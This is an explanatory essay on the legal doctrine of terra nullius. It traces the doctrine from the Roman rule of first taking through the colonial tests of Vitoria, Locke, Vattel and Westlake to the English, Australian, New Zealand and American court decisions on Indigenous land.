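# Terra nullius and the colonial treatment of inhabited land as unowned

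## The rule that an unowned thing belongs to the first taker

Terra nullius is Latin for "land belonging to no one". In international law it means territory under no state's sovereignty, which a state can therefore acquire by occupying it. Historians and courts also use the term for the reasoning by which European states, over several centuries, treated inhabited land as if it had no owner or no ruler, and took it. In 1975 the International Court of Justice declined to treat Western Sahara that way, and in 1992 the High Court of Australia refused to let the idea bar Indigenous claims to land. Much of the conduct the phrase now describes took place before the phrase was in use. Ford and Clemens (2019) find it nowhere in the archive of colonial administration between James Cook's secret instructions of 1768 and the Act of 1900 that created the Australian Commonwealth. The underlying rule, that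 an unowned thing belongs to the first taker, is far older and comes from the Roman law of property.

### The captured animal

Roman lawyers called a thing without an owner *res nullius*, "a thing of no one", and their usual example was a wild animal. A hunter who catches a deer in a forest owns it from that moment, with no purchase, gift or court order. *Justinian's Institutes* (translated 1932), the law textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century, bases this rule on natural reason, which gives an unowned thing to the first person who takes possession of it. The jurist Gaius had put the rule in nearly the same words some four centuries earlier, in a passage that appears in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Gaius*. Acquiring an unowned thing by taking possession of it with the intention of keeping it is called occupation (*occupatio*).

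The taker must actually possess the thing. Roman jurists argued about a hunter who has badly wounded an animal and is still chasing it. Trebatius thought the animal already belonged to the hunter as long as he kept chasing it. The texts in Ames Foundation's *Commentators* show that most others disagreed, because so much can happen before the hunter catches it. Justinian sided with them. Wanting the animal or seeing it first is not enough. If a captured animal later escapes and gets out of sight, it is unowned again and the next person may take it.

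Geese, however, are tame, so if yours take fright and fly out of sight they are still yours, and anyone who keeps them for gain commits theft. A field under floodwater likewise stays with its owner. Under another Roman text in the Ames Foundation collection, the passage of time does not count against a farmer who has stopped cultivating his fields out of fear. So a taker could not conclude that a thing was unowned just because he saw no owner. He had to be right about what kind of thing it was and about its history.

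Some things that belong to no one still cannot be acquired by taking them. In Roman law, a consecrated temple has no owner and cannot be acquired. Medieval lawyers added the case of a free man, who belongs to no one but does not become the property of a person who seizes him. The gloss of Accursius, the standard medieval commentary, explains that the rule covers only things that a person can own.

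### From things to territory

Justinian applies the rule to land in a case he describes as rare. When a new island rises in the sea, the first person to occupy it owns it. The island becomes private property, just as the hunter's deer does. To turn this into a rule about countries, lawyers had to substitute a state for the hunter and a territory for the animal.

The rule was easily extended from private property to territory because states were already seen as landowners. In *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty*, a chapter of a standard international law textbook, Crawford (2019) describes the traditional view of territory as real estate and the state as its proprietor. Rulers sold territory, leased it and left it in their wills, usually with little regard for what the inhabitants wanted. On this view, a country without a state could look like land without an owner. Lesaffer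 (2005), in *Argument from Roman Law in Current International Law*, treats the occupation of terra nullius as one of two leading examples of such borrowing from private law.

According to *European Colonial Law and Appropriation Practices in the Americas*, historians agree that no universal European colonial law existed until the late nineteenth century; there were several competing "laws of nations", and writers disagreed within each of them. The argument from occupation was nevertheless widespread. The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice calls it the most important justification for modern European empires, but stresses that many who discussed it did so to deny that Europeans had any right to colonise (Fitzmaurice (2014), in *Beyond "terra nullius"*).

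The Roman requirements carried over fairly well into international law. In the *Eastern Greenland* case of 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice required a state that claimed territory by continued display of authority to show an intention to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of authority. These correspond to the hunter's intention and his grip on the animal. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, the United States claimed an island through Spain, whose sailors had discovered it in the sixteenth century. The arbitrator, Max Huber, held that discovery gave at most an incomplete title, which Spain had to complete within a reasonable time by effective occupation. Discovery alone was thus like wounding a deer without catching it. Huber ruled for the Netherlands, which could show that it had exercised authority peacefully from 1700 to 1906.

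How much authority a state must exercise over land to claim it depends on the place. On Clipperton Island, which is remote and uninhabited in the Pacific, a state needed to exercise very little. A French lieutenant proclaimed French sovereignty in 1858, the French consulate notified the government of Hawaii, and then France did nothing for almost forty years. In 1897 a French ship found three Americans collecting guano there, and a Mexican gunboat arrived the same year. Mexico based its claim on an old Spanish discovery. The arbitrator preferred the French proclamation because neither Spain nor Mexico had ever acted as sovereign there.

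The analogy fits inhabited land much less well. Between states, government activity counts as possession, and Crawford notes that local peoples' use of land generally lacks this character and is "only tangentially relevant". So people can have fished and farmed a coast for centuries, and be first there in any ordinary sense, without counting as the first taker in a dispute between two states.

### Governing a place and owning it

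France governs Lyon, taxing its residents, policing its streets and running its courts, but it does not own the residents' houses. If France handed the city to another state by treaty, the new government would take over the taxes and the courts, but a woman who owned a flat before the transfer would still own it afterwards. Likewise, a foreigner who buys a house in Lyon gains no power to make laws there.

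Sovereignty is the power to govern a territory, while ownership is the right to use the land, keep others off it, and sell it. One party can hold both, but proving that it holds one does not prove that it holds the other.

Europeans in the colonies distinguished between owning land and governing it, at least when it suited them. In 1625 the Dutch West India Company instructed its people in North America to extinguish Indian claims to land "by persuasion or purchase", and in 1626 the Dutch made a purchase agreement with the Lenape of Manhattan. *European Colonial Law and Appropriation Practices in the Americas* describes such purchases as transferring property but not jurisdiction. In Virginia, Powhatan's successor Opechancanough continued to exercise authority in areas where the English had settled, and in 1622 the Virginia Company complained about his control over its land sales.

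The older vocabulary did not always separate owning land from ruling it. English claims in the New World rested on *imperium*, meaning independent sovereignty, and *dominium*, which a book reviewed in Reviews in History defines as the right "to possess and rule" territory.

"Terra nullius" has been defined in two ways. Crawford defines it as land under no state's sovereignty or authority. Benton and Straumann (2010), in *Acquiring Empire by Law*, define it as land without owners, and regard "land without sovereignty" as a later sense that developed in nineteenth-century international law. If no European government recognised a village's headman as a sovereign, a European lawyer might well call the village terra nullius under the first definition, but under the second he would have to claim that nobody owned its houses and orchards. Fitzmaurice finds that colonial arguments moved between questions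 of sovereignty and ownership, with the emphasis varying according to each empire's aims.

### Occupation, cession and conquest

A state can acquire territory by occupation only where no one is already sovereign. Where someone is, the traditional law offered two main alternatives, cession and conquest. Cession is a transfer by agreement, normally a treaty, as when Russia ceded Alaska to the United States in 1867. Conquest is acquisition by force, which states once accepted as lawful and international law now prohibits. Textbooks add accretion, where a coastline or riverbank grows by natural processes, and prescription, where a state governs another's territory for so long without protest that the other's claim lapses. In a passage that Benton and Straumann discuss, Cicero gave a similar list of origins for private property: long occupation by people who came into empty land, victory in war,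 or law and agreement.

Lawyers sort these methods by where the title comes from. Occupation gives an *original* title, which begins with the taker, as a hunter's right to his catch does. Cession gives a *derivative* title, which comes from an earlier holder. Writers disagree about which kind of title conquest gives.

A derivative title can be no better than the title of the person who gave it, because nobody can give what he does not have. The Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto used this principle against his own king in the sixteenth century. One justification for Spanish rule in the Americas was that the emperor had inherited the Romans' lordship of the whole world. Soto replied that the Romans had never held the Americas and so could not have passed them on, any more than the French could appoint a king of Spain. He wrote that he did not know by what right Spain kept its new overseas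 empire.

An original title does not depend on an earlier holder's right being sound, and that seems to be a large part of its attraction for a coloniser. It also involves no price and no treaty whose terms somebody might later invoke. A power that claims land by treaty admits that someone was there to make the treaty with. European powers admitted this in Africa in the late nineteenth century, when they signed large numbers of agreements with local rulers. Crawford classes the result as a form of derivative title, distinct from mere occupation. These treaties often gave the rulers little protection. Britain signed one with the Kings and Chiefs of Old Calabar, in the Niger Delta, in 1884. Nigeria later argued before the International Court of Justice that the treaty had made Old Calabar a protectorate and left title with its rulers. The Court disagreed and held that, under the law of the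 time, Britain had been free to settle the boundary with Germany in 1913.

Crawford thinks the list of "modes" is unsound in principle and the division into original and derivative has no practical value, because tribunals compare what two rival states actually did and decide which has the better claim. This describes modern boundary cases persuasively, but it matters less for the colonial argument, which depended on whether the land had an earlier holder.

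### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the reasoning that took colonisers from the captured deer to the inhabited country runs like this:

1. What has no owner goes to the first taker.
2. These inhabitants do not count as owners or sovereigns.
3. So the newcomer acquires sovereignty by occupation.
4. So the newcomer also owns the land.

The argument works for an empty island, because step 2 excludes nobody and no one's house or field prevents step 4. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist of the early seventeenth century, described the origin of his own country this way, writing that the Batavi found the land empty, took it for farming, and became its lords by a "very just law of nature".

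A person can accept that an unowned thing belongs to its first taker and still deny that this gives newcomers title to inhabited land. Francisco de Vitoria, a theologian at Salamanca, did so in the 1530s. He applied the Roman rule about wild animals to the Americas, where the first takers were obviously the people already living there. He held that they had true dominion, both public and private, just as Christians did, so the Spanish discovery of their country gave Spain no title to it. Benton and Straumann read Vitoria as defending both the inhabitants' sovereignty and their private ownership, against Fitzmaurice, who reads him more narrowly. On either reading, the rule protects the inhabitants from the newcomer. Grotius argued similarly in 1609 that the East Indies had rulers in possession and so were not *res nullius*.

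The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, a claim about particular people that nothing in the Roman rule supports. Anyone who relies on it needs a further reason why the inhabitants do not count, such as that they do not farm, do not stay in one place, or have no government a European would recognise. If that reason is bad, the newcomer is taking something that already has an owner, like the man who keeps his neighbour's geese.

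Step 4 can fail even when step 2 is partly right, because the phrase "owners or sovereigns" joins two claims. Suppose the people of the village with the orchards had no sovereign, in whatever sense the law of the day required. Then a European state might acquire sovereignty over the village, as step 3 says. It would govern people who own orchards, as France governs people who own flats in Lyon. To acquire the orchards too, it would have to show separately that no one owned them, or find a rule in its own law that gives a new sovereign the land of the people it governs.

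## The tests used to decide that inhabited land had no owner

European writers gave different reasons at different times for step 2, the claim that a country's inhabitants do not count as its owners or sovereigns. Each reason amounts to a test that some peoples pass and others fail. The tests often give conflicting results, and two of the writers attached conditions that would have ruled out much of what colonisers did.

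### Sin, unbelief and reason

In *The First Relectio*, in 1539, Vitoria (spelled Victoria in the English edition) examined the reasons then available for denying that the peoples of the Americas owned their goods, and rejected them all. He argued that because these peoples held their goods peacefully when the Spaniards arrived, anyone who wanted to take those goods had to show why the holders were not owners. He could think of only a few possible reasons: they were sinners, they were unbelievers, or they lacked the use of reason.

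John Wycliffe, the English reformer, taught that nobody in mortal sin owns anything, but the Council of Constance condemned that teaching. Vitoria also rejected unbelief as a reason to deny ownership. Christians accepted that Muslims and Jews owned their property, and he thought it would be harsh to deny the same to people who had never wronged Christians.

Vitoria spends longer on the test of reason. He argues that ownership is a right, and that only a being that can be wronged can have rights. Driving a wolf off its prey does not wrong the wolf, and closing a window does not wrong the sun. Small children cannot reason yet, but taking a child's inheritance does wrong the child, so children can own things. Vitoria thinks the permanently insane can probably own things too, though he leaves their position in civil law to the jurists.

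Vitoria's test for ownership is whether a people can suffer a wrong, which is very easy to meet. He then argues that the peoples of the Americas meet a much stricter test, because they have ordered communities, magistrates, marriage, laws, workshops and trade, all of which take reason. Later writers turned some items on this list into conditions for holding territory. Vitoria treats them only as evidence that the people can reason, and under his test a people without magistrates or workshops could still suffer a wrong.

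Aristotle claimed that some people are slaves by nature. Vitoria takes this to mean that people of weak understanding benefit from guidance, which gives nobody the right to seize their inheritance. He also rejects the claim that the inhabitants had agreed to accept the king of Spain as their lord. He says that they did not know what they were agreeing to, and that the Spaniards were armed when they asked a timid crowd for its consent.

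Vitoria accepted some forms of Spanish power. He held that Spaniards had a right to travel and trade in the Americas, and to dig for unclaimed gold wherever the inhabitants let other foreigners do so. If the inhabitants refused and persuasion failed, the Spaniards could defend themselves and, as a last resort, seize cities for their own safety. But he considered inhabitants who attacked armed strangers out of fear to be innocent, and against them he allowed only self-defense. Later in the century the jurist Alberico Gentili approved of the Spanish wars outright, because he thought the inhabitants had sinned against human nature. Neither argument depended on the land having no owner, so anyone who wanted to take the land itself without a war or a purchase needed a different theory of ownership.

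### Labour and enclosure

John Locke supplied one in chapter 5 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), although his question was about individuals. God gave the earth to everyone in common, so how can one person come to own a piece of it? His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Each person owns himself, and therefore his own labour.
2. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes his labour with it.
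3. The thing now contains something of his, so nobody else may take it.
4. This holds at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others.

For Locke, a person who gathers acorns owns them through the labour of gathering. With land, the labour he has in mind is mostly farming. A man owns as much land as he tills, plants, improves and can use the produce of, and his work separates it from the land held in common.

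Locke takes many of his examples from America. An Indian who kills a deer owns the venison, because hunting is labour, but he does not own the forest. Locke describes him as someone who knows no enclosure and is "still a tenant in common". Locke also suggests that ten well-farmed acres in Devon yield more than a thousand acres of American woodland. By this reasoning, a settler who fences a field in that woodland takes nothing that belongs to the hunter, provided plenty of woodland remains, and adds to the world's supply of food.

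Much depends on what counts as labour. A herder who digs a well and keeps it clear for thirty years has worked on the land by any ordinary standard, and so have people who burn the grass each season to bring back game. The word "improves" could easily cover both. Many Native Americans pass the test even on the narrowest reading, because peoples along the eastern seaboard grew maize.

Locke is more careful about commons in England, where villagers shared pasture that nobody had ploughed. He agrees that an outsider could not fence off a piece of this land, because the law of the country protects it as a compact among the people who share it. A clan that tells its neighbours where they may hunt seems to have a compact of the same kind, but Locke does not explain how to distinguish its land from the original common that anybody may enclose. He seems to assume that the American woods were the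 original common.

Locke also required that anyone who takes land leave "enough, and as good" for others. One farm in a large forest may leave the hunters as well off as before, but the thousandth will not, especially if farmers take the riverbanks first. An area that is ample for a farming family may also be far too small for a family that lives on deer. Read strictly, the condition stops settlement at about the point where settlement begins to hurt the people already there. A defender of Locke can answer that farming produces so much more that even those who lose land end up richer, but that is true only if they get a share of the produce, and nothing in chapter 5 obliges the settlers to give them one.

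Even where Locke's argument works, it justifies a farmer's ownership of a field, not a king's sovereignty over a continent. In a later chapter, Locke denies that conquest, even in a just war, entitles the victor to the land of the people he defeats.

### Cultivation

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel made a similar argument about whole nations in his *Law of Nations* (1758), which Liberty Fund's *Vattel* calls the most important book on its subject in that century. In section 81 of Book I, he argues that natural law obliges every nation to cultivate its land, because the earth exists to feed mankind and cannot do so unless people farm it. Living by hunting or herding was acceptable when the world had few people, but if every nation lived by hunting, fishing and wild fruit now, he reckons, the globe could not support a tenth of its population. In his view, nations that still live this way hold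 more land than they would need if they worked harder, and they have no reason to complain if crowded and industrious nations take part of it.

Vattel deliberately applies this test unevenly across the Americas. He calls the conquest of Peru and Mexico "a notorious usurpation" because he regards them as civilised empires. He treats North America differently because, in his view, its peoples "rather ranged through than inhabited" it. In section 209 he writes that their unsettled habitation was not a true and legal possession, and that Europeans could lawfully settle land of which these peoples "made no actual and constant use".

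But Vattel attaches several conditions. A nation may seek land beyond its borders only to the extent that its own land cannot supply its needs. It must settle or use the new land, because neither a monument left by passing sailors nor a pope's grant gives title. The colonists must also keep "within just bounds", and Book II makes clear that this means leaving the inhabitants enough land. A state that landed a few hundred people and claimed half a continent would not meet these conditions.

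Vattel's treatment of herders seems inconsistent. Section 81 groups people who live by their flocks with hunters, as people who avoid labour. In Book II, however, he says that Arab pastoralists possess their country because they use it in their own manner and no one else may dictate how they live. Another nation may narrow their boundaries only if it absolutely needs land. He may have thought that herders use their land more fully than hunters do, but he does not extend to hunters the principle that people may live in their own way.

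Two modern judges have read Vattel in opposite ways. In *Mabo*, Justice Brennan cited him as the first to justify applying terra nullius to inhabited territory on the ground that the inhabitants did not cultivate it. In *Western Sahara* (1975), Judge Ammoun cited him, along with Vitoria, as an authority for limiting terra nullius to empty land.

Judge Ammoun's reading fits section 207, where Vattel says a nation may take a country that it finds "uninhabited, and without an owner". It conflicts with section 209, where Vattel allows settlement on land he knows is inhabited. Brennan reads section 209 correctly, but he dates its argument to the end of the eighteenth century, about forty years too late (he was citing a 1797 edition), and Locke had made much the same argument before Vattel was born. Brennan's summary also omits that Vattel lets newcomers take only surplus land and requires them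 to leave the rest, which is much less than treating a whole inhabited country as unowned.

### Hunger and the deer park

The cultivation argument deserves a better defence than most colonisers gave it. Suppose a hundred people hunt across a valley that could feed ten thousand, and ten thousand people next door are starving. It is hard to believe that the hundred may keep all the others out. People have property rights partly because they need things to live, so a right that lets a few exclude many from the means of life is difficult to justify. This reasoning would apply equally to a rich farmer who left most of his land idle during a famine, so it does not depend on thinking hunters inferior.

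One objection to the cultivation test is that Europeans did not apply it to each other. Kings and nobles kept forests and parks for deer, discouraged farming there, and punished people who hunted without permission. No lawyer concluded that this land was unowned and could be claimed by whoever ploughed it first. In section 78, Vattel says that a sovereign should not let anyone acquire large tracts and leave them uncultivated, but he expects the owner's own government to regulate this and gives foreigners no right to move in. He also describes Spain as the most fertile and worst cultivated country in Europe, but never suggests that its neighbours could settle the neglected parts.

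Hunting on land cannot show that it has no owner, since a duke who hunted in his deer park still owned it. A defender of the test might reply that European law had established who owned the deer park, while nothing had established who owned the American forest. The disagreement is then about whether the hunters' own rules count as law. If a clan has boundaries that its neighbours respect, its ownership is as well established as the duke's, and anyone who denies this needs a reason other than hunting for ignoring the clan's rules.

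Vattel's chapter on trade is also hard to reconcile with his argument about land in section 209. In the trade chapter, he says that nations ought to sell each other what they can spare at a fair price. But he calls the buyer's right imperfect, meaning that the buyer may ask but not use force, and he lets owners judge their own needs. (He reserves cases of extreme necessity for a later book.) Applied to land, this would let Europeans make offers that the peoples of North America could refuse. Section 209 instead lets the Europeans decide how much land the inhabitants can spare. Vattel himself seems uneasy about this. He praises the Puritans of New England and William Penn for buying their land from the Indians, although on his theory they did not have to pay for the surplus.

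Scarcity also justifies less than colonisers took. In the valley example, the starving people have a strong claim to food and probably to some of the land, but not obviously a right to all of it or to govern the hundred hunters permanently. The claim depends on need, so it fails if the newcomers are land speculators or use the land in a way that feeds few people. Many nineteenth-century colonists in Australia ran sheep over very large areas, which is close to the way of life that section 81 condemns.

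Finally, the test relied on facts that visitors could easily get wrong. Land under long fallow looks unfarmed, and a seasonal camp looks abandoned for most of the year. Unlike the Roman rule about the frightened farmer, the cultivation test made no allowance for people driven from their fields by war or disease.

### A government that Europeans could live under

By the late nineteenth century many international lawyers cared less about how people used land than about how they governed it. John Westlake, who taught at Cambridge, set out a test based on government in 1894. He wrote that when Europeans arrive among African or American peoples, the first necessity is a government that can let the Europeans carry on the complex life they had at home, keep European powers from fighting over the place, and protect the natives as well as they were protected before. Westlake thought that the Asian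 empires could provide such a government, so other states had to treat their territory as having a sovereign. Where the inhabitants could not provide one, he thought a European state could acquire sovereignty without their consent.

He held that "of uncivilised natives international law takes no account", and that their treatment fell to the conscience of whichever state governed them, though he did not claim that they had no rights. He thought international society was too weakly organised to enforce rules for the benefit of outsiders, and that such rules would either fall out of use or give states a respectable excuse for selfish wars.

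At the Berlin conference on Africa in January 1885, the American delegate, John Kasson, proposed that the powers seek the voluntary consent of the people whose country they took, except where those people had provoked the aggression. The German chairman said that the conference hesitated to express an opinion on such delicate questions, and the conference only recorded the proposal in its minutes. Westlake approved of this outcome. He argued that if a title depended on consent, a rival power could always find a flaw in it, because outsiders rarely knew who in a tribe had authority to cede land or what formalities the tribe required.

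Westlake argued that chiefs could transfer only what they understood, and that they did not understand European sovereignty. In an 1890 treaty, Umtasa, a chief in Manica, supposedly granted the British South Africa Company the right to run banks, tramways, telephones and sewage works. Westlake dismissed this as jargon to which Umtasa could not have given intelligent consent. He preferred an 1889 agreement in which the Makololo chiefs promised peace and free access and undertook not to cede land to other powers without British approval.

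Vitoria and Westlake both refused to rely on consent that people gave without understanding it. Vitoria concluded that such consent gave the Spaniards no title, while Westlake later concluded that Europeans did not need it.

A more basic fault of Westlake's test is that it measures whether a government suits the newcomers, which says little about whether the country already has one. A people could settle its disputes and defend its borders for centuries and still fail the test once prospectors arrived. Westlake took their arrival as given, writing that "the inflow of the white race cannot be stopped" where there was land to farm or ore to mine. He added that keeping whites out would also require a government on the spot strong enough to do it. In practice, a people counted as sovereign if it could control Europeans. Its inability to do so is a poor reason for saying that nobody had governed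 the place before, though the test may fairly describe how power worked in the 1890s.

Westlake distinguished governing land from owning it much more clearly than Vattel did. He accepted that settled farmers understand property in land, that settlers could buy land from them under native law, and that a European state that later became sovereign there had to respect the resulting rights, though this duty was only moral if the rights belonged to its own subjects. On his view, step 3 of the colonial argument could succeed and step 4 still fail. But he thought hunters and nomads might have so slight a connection with any particular land that they hardly shared the idea of owning it. He used this to explain why American courts gave Indians only a right of occupancy, but declined to ask whether all the tribes had been hunters.

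This may have been one professor's view rather than the law of the time. *History of an Illusion*, an article by David Kennedy discussed in *The Invention of a Tradition*, argues that twentieth-century lawyers projected much of their picture of nineteenth-century international law back onto the period. The literature on native peoples was certainly thin. Snow (1919), in *The Question of Aborigines in the Law and Practice of Nations*, reports that when the US State Department asked for a collection of authorities in 1918, the compiler could find no treatise, or even a chapter in a book on international law, to use as a guide.

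Other writers used different tests. The Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore considered both civilisation and use, and defended the colonisation of land that uncivilised peoples had no use for. Mark Lindley, an English lawyer, surveyed four centuries of legal opinion in a 1926 book on acquiring what he called backward territory. He found that most writers thought a politically organised people's land had an owner, however "backward" the people. On his own test, land was open to occupation only if it was empty or its inhabitants were isolated individuals who did not act together politically. The International Court of Justice used a similar test in 1975.

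Lindley's test is much easier to meet than Westlake's, since a people can act together politically without being able to police foreign miners. But it still depends on an outsider recognising political organisation. Lindley thought Australia had contained no political society for Britain to deal with.

### Three peoples under five tests

Three hypothetical peoples in neighbouring valleys can illustrate the differences. The first are farmers who live in a village with a headman. Each family inherits its fields, and the village shares the woods. The second are herders who move with the rains. Each lineage digs and maintains its own wells, and other lineages ask permission before watering animals there. The third are hunter-gatherers. Each clan has an estate with known boundaries, and outsiders need its permission to hunt or camp there. All three peoples are too small to police a mining town.

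| | Farming village | Herders with seasonal wells | Foragers with clan estates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The people's own rules** | Families own fields; the village owns the woods | Lineages own wells and control access to them | Clans own estates and control access to them |
| **Vitoria: can they suffer a wrong?** | Owned | Owned | Owned |
| **Locke: have they worked the land?** | Fields owned; woods open to whoever clears them | Animals owned, and perhaps the wells; pasture open | Game owned once caught; the ground open |
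| **Vattel: do they cultivate it?** | Owned | Book I: surplus open. Book II: closed unless the newcomers have an absolute want of land | Surplus open, if the newcomers need it and leave enough |
| **Westlake: can they govern Europeans?** | Sovereignty open; families keep their fields | Sovereignty open; property in wells likely, in pasture doubtful | Sovereignty open; a right of occupancy at most |
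| **Lindley: do they act together politically?** | Sovereignty closed | Closed if the lineages act together | Closed if the clans act together |

Some of these entries are debatable. On a generous reading of Locke, the foragers own the ground they burn and tend, and Westlake might have found more property among the herders than his general remarks suggest. Changing an entry only means reading one of these writers differently, and it does not affect the top row, because the clans' boundaries are the same whether the visitor applies Vitoria's test or Vattel's.

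The tests give different answers about a foraging clan's estate, even if the clan's conduct stays the same. Under Vitoria's test, a stranger who takes the estate is a thief. Under Locke's, he may fence a field there while enough good land remains, and under Vattel's, his nation may settle the part that the clan does not need. Under Westlake's, his government may rule the clan without its consent, but under Lindley's it may not if the clans hold councils and make decisions together.

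The farmers have the strongest case under almost every test, though even they can lose their independence under Westlake's. They should keep their fields under all five. But English law had a rule that made the new sovereign the owner of the land, and English lawyers combined it with a version of the cultivation test that William Blackstone had included in his account of how colonies began.

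## How English law made the Crown the owner of inhabited land

### Two kinds of colony

William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), the first account of English law as an organised system, has a short passage on which law applies in a new colony. Blackstone recognises two kinds of colony. In one, English people find land "desart and uncultivated" and settle it. In the other, the land is already cultivated and Britain gains it by conquest or treaty.

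Settlers in an empty country have no other law to live under, so English law applies there from the first day, as far as it suits a new colony. Lawyers came to call such a place a settled colony. A conquered or ceded country already has laws, which stay in force until the king changes them.

Suppose the families in a village own orchards under local custom. If Britain conquers the village, its customs continue and the families still own the orchards. If English lawyers instead treat the village as uninhabited, English law is the only law there, and the families have no title under it. English land law traces every private title back to the Crown, so land that nobody else owns belongs to the Crown. A decision about which law applies can therefore transfer the orchards from the families to the Crown without anyone examining whether the families owned them.

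Blackstone's two descriptions leave unclear how to classify a country where people lived but did not farm. Lavery argues in *'Not Purely of Law'* that "desart" meant uninhabited or abandoned, so that every inhabited country counted as conquered or ceded. The surrounding text mostly supports this reading. Blackstone's example of a place where English law applied at once is "an uninhabited country". He also puts most of British America among the conquered or ceded colonies, and remarks that he will not ask with what natural justice the settlers drove out the natives. In his second volume he accepts that nations may send colonists to empty countries but doubts that they may seize inhabited ones. But he did write "uncultivated", and later lawyers used that word to bring the cultivation test into English law.

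### New South Wales becomes an uninhabited country

Britain originally intended to claim inhabited land in Australia only with consent. The legal historian Stuart Banner, in *Why Terra Nullius?* (2005), points out that James Cook's secret instructions of 1768 told him to take possession of convenient places "with the consent of the natives", and to claim the country without consent only if he found it uninhabited. In the 1780s, when officials wanted somewhere to send convicts, they first tried to buy an island in the Gambia River. Their approach had changed by 1787, when Arthur Phillip, the first governor of New South Wales, sailed with orders to land, protect his people from attack and start farming. His orders did not require him to ask for consent or buy land.

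The colony's legal classification came up a generation later, when Governor Lachlan Macquarie and Judge Barron Field disagreed in 1819 about whether the governor could tax the colonists or only Parliament could. The king could tax a conquered province on his own authority, but not a settled colony. The government's law officers in London sided with the judge. They advised that the king had taken possession of New South Wales "as desert and uninhabited", rather than acquiring it by conquest or cession. In 1822 James Stephen, a lawyer at the Colonial Office, used the same reasoning to deny the next governor the power to make law by proclamation.

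The classification was first used to protect colonists against their governor, and nobody in either dispute spoke for Aboriginal people. It was also false, as officials in Sydney had known for thirty years. Phillip had reported soon after landing that the natives were far more numerous than anyone had supposed. David Collins, the colony's first judge, wrote that a man he called Ben-nil-long owned the island of Me-mel near Sydney Cove, had inherited it from his father and meant to leave it to a friend. Collins added that other people held similar hereditary property undisturbed.

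A legal fiction can be harmless if lawyers use it only for the purpose they invented it for. Treating New South Wales "as if" it were empty was a workable way to decide who could tax the settlers, but it was not evidence of who owned Me-mel.

### Batman's purchase

In 1835 a group of investors led by John Batman bought more than half a million acres near Port Phillip Bay, where Melbourne now stands, from Aboriginal people in return for annual payments of blankets, knives, clothing and other goods. The sellers probably did not understand the deed as a permanent transfer. The buyers accepted that the Crown had to confirm the purchase, but argued that the Aboriginal people, not the Crown, had the right to sell the land.

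The governor, Richard Bourke, responded with a proclamation declaring such agreements void against the Crown and warning that anyone who occupied the land without the government's permission would be a trespasser. The investors then hired Stephen Lushington, a leading barrister, who advised that he did not think the Crown owned the land. The government's own lawyers replied that British colonies had long forbidden private purchases from indigenous people, so the deal was invalid regardless of who owned the land. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, went further and rejected Lushington's opinion. He wrote that accepting it "would subvert the foundation on which all Proprietary rights in New South Wales" rested.

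If anything, the ban on private purchases suggests that the inhabitants owned the land, since a rule that only the Crown may buy from them makes little sense unless they have something to sell. The ban worked this way in North America, where George III's Royal Proclamation of 1763 reserved to the Indians the land they had not ceded or sold. It forbade private people to buy that land, citing "great Frauds and Abuses", and allowed purchases only in the Crown's name at a public meeting of the Indians concerned. In New South Wales the Crown also insisted on being the only buyer, but it did not buy land from the inhabitants.

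### "No other proprietor"

The fullest judicial statement of Glenelg's position came twelve years later, in *Attorney-General v Brown* (1847). The Crown had granted land in New South Wales but kept the right to the minerals, and Brown dug coal there anyway. He argued that the Crown had never owned the colony's land and so could not reserve the coal.

Chief Justice Alfred Stephen rejected the challenge in the Supreme Court of New South Wales. He held that the colony's "waste lands" had belonged to the Crown since 1788, "for there is no other proprietor of such lands", in a passage included in *Does settlement deliver absolute and complete ownership to the Crown?*, a teaching resource from Australia's National Film and Sound Archive. In England, the king's original ownership of all land was a fiction that explained how landholders came to hold from him, but Stephen thought the Crown's occupancy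 of a newly discovered country settled by British subjects was "no fiction".

"Waste land" meant land that the Crown had not yet granted to anyone. In 1847 that was most of the colony, and Aboriginal people were living on a great deal of it. Stephen's reasoning seems to go like this:

1. English law is the only law in the colony.
2. In English law, private title to land comes from a Crown grant.
3. Nobody has a grant of the waste lands.
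4. So they have no proprietor except the Crown.

The argument depends on its first premise, because if Aboriginal law also counted, a court would have to look for owners under that law before it could say there were none. The support for that premise was the advice lawyers had given about Macquarie's taxes.

*The Mabo Judgment in the Light of Imperial Land Policy* reads *Brown* as a ruling that the colony had no native title. The court's reasoning implies this, but neither side had a reason to argue the point. Brown wanted the coal for himself, so showing that it belonged to an Aboriginal clan would not have helped him.

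### The same law in New Zealand and America

English-speaking judges elsewhere reached different conclusions from much the same materials. In 1840 representatives of the Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in New Zealand. In the English text, the chiefs ceded sovereignty and gave the Crown the first right to buy their lands, and the Crown guaranteed them possession for as long as they wished to keep those lands. (The Māori text refers to government rather than sovereignty, and people still argue about what the chiefs gave up.) Under the English text, Britain gained the power to govern New Zealand, as in step 3 of the colonial argument, but the Māori still owned the land, contrary to step 4.

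In 1847 the Supreme Court of New Zealand heard a claim from a man who had bought land directly from Māori. The judgment, printed as *Legal Judgment on Land Claims*, repeats the "no fiction" passage from *Brown*, which the Sydney court had decided that February. But the New Zealand court first set a condition, holding that the soil vests entirely in the Crown as soon as "the right of the native owner is withdrawn". The Sydney court had used the passage to describe the Crown's existing occupancy of waste lands, whereas in New Zealand it would apply only after Māori had sold the land.

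The United States inherited English land law and had reached a similar position a generation earlier. In *Johnson v M'Intosh* (1823), one side claimed land through private purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples in the 1770s, and the other through a later grant from the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the grant. Chief Justice John Marshall explained that European powers had needed a rule to keep them from fighting each other over the continent, and had agreed that discovery gave title "against all other European governments". Only the discovering nation could then acquire the soil from its inhabitants. Until it did, the Indians kept a right of occupancy, which the United States could extinguish by purchase or conquest. The New Zealand court also limited discovery in this way. *Legal Discussion on Land Title*, another part of its judgment, describes England's title by discovery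 as holding "as between England and the other European nations".

The private buyers in *Johnson* lost, as Batman's group had, because only the government could buy the Indians' right to the land, whereas the Crown's position in Australia was that Aboriginal people had no such right to sell. No Indians were party to the case. In *Worcester v Georgia* (1832), Marshall wrote that he found it hard to understand how people on one side of the world could have any original claim to rule those on the other, or to own their land.

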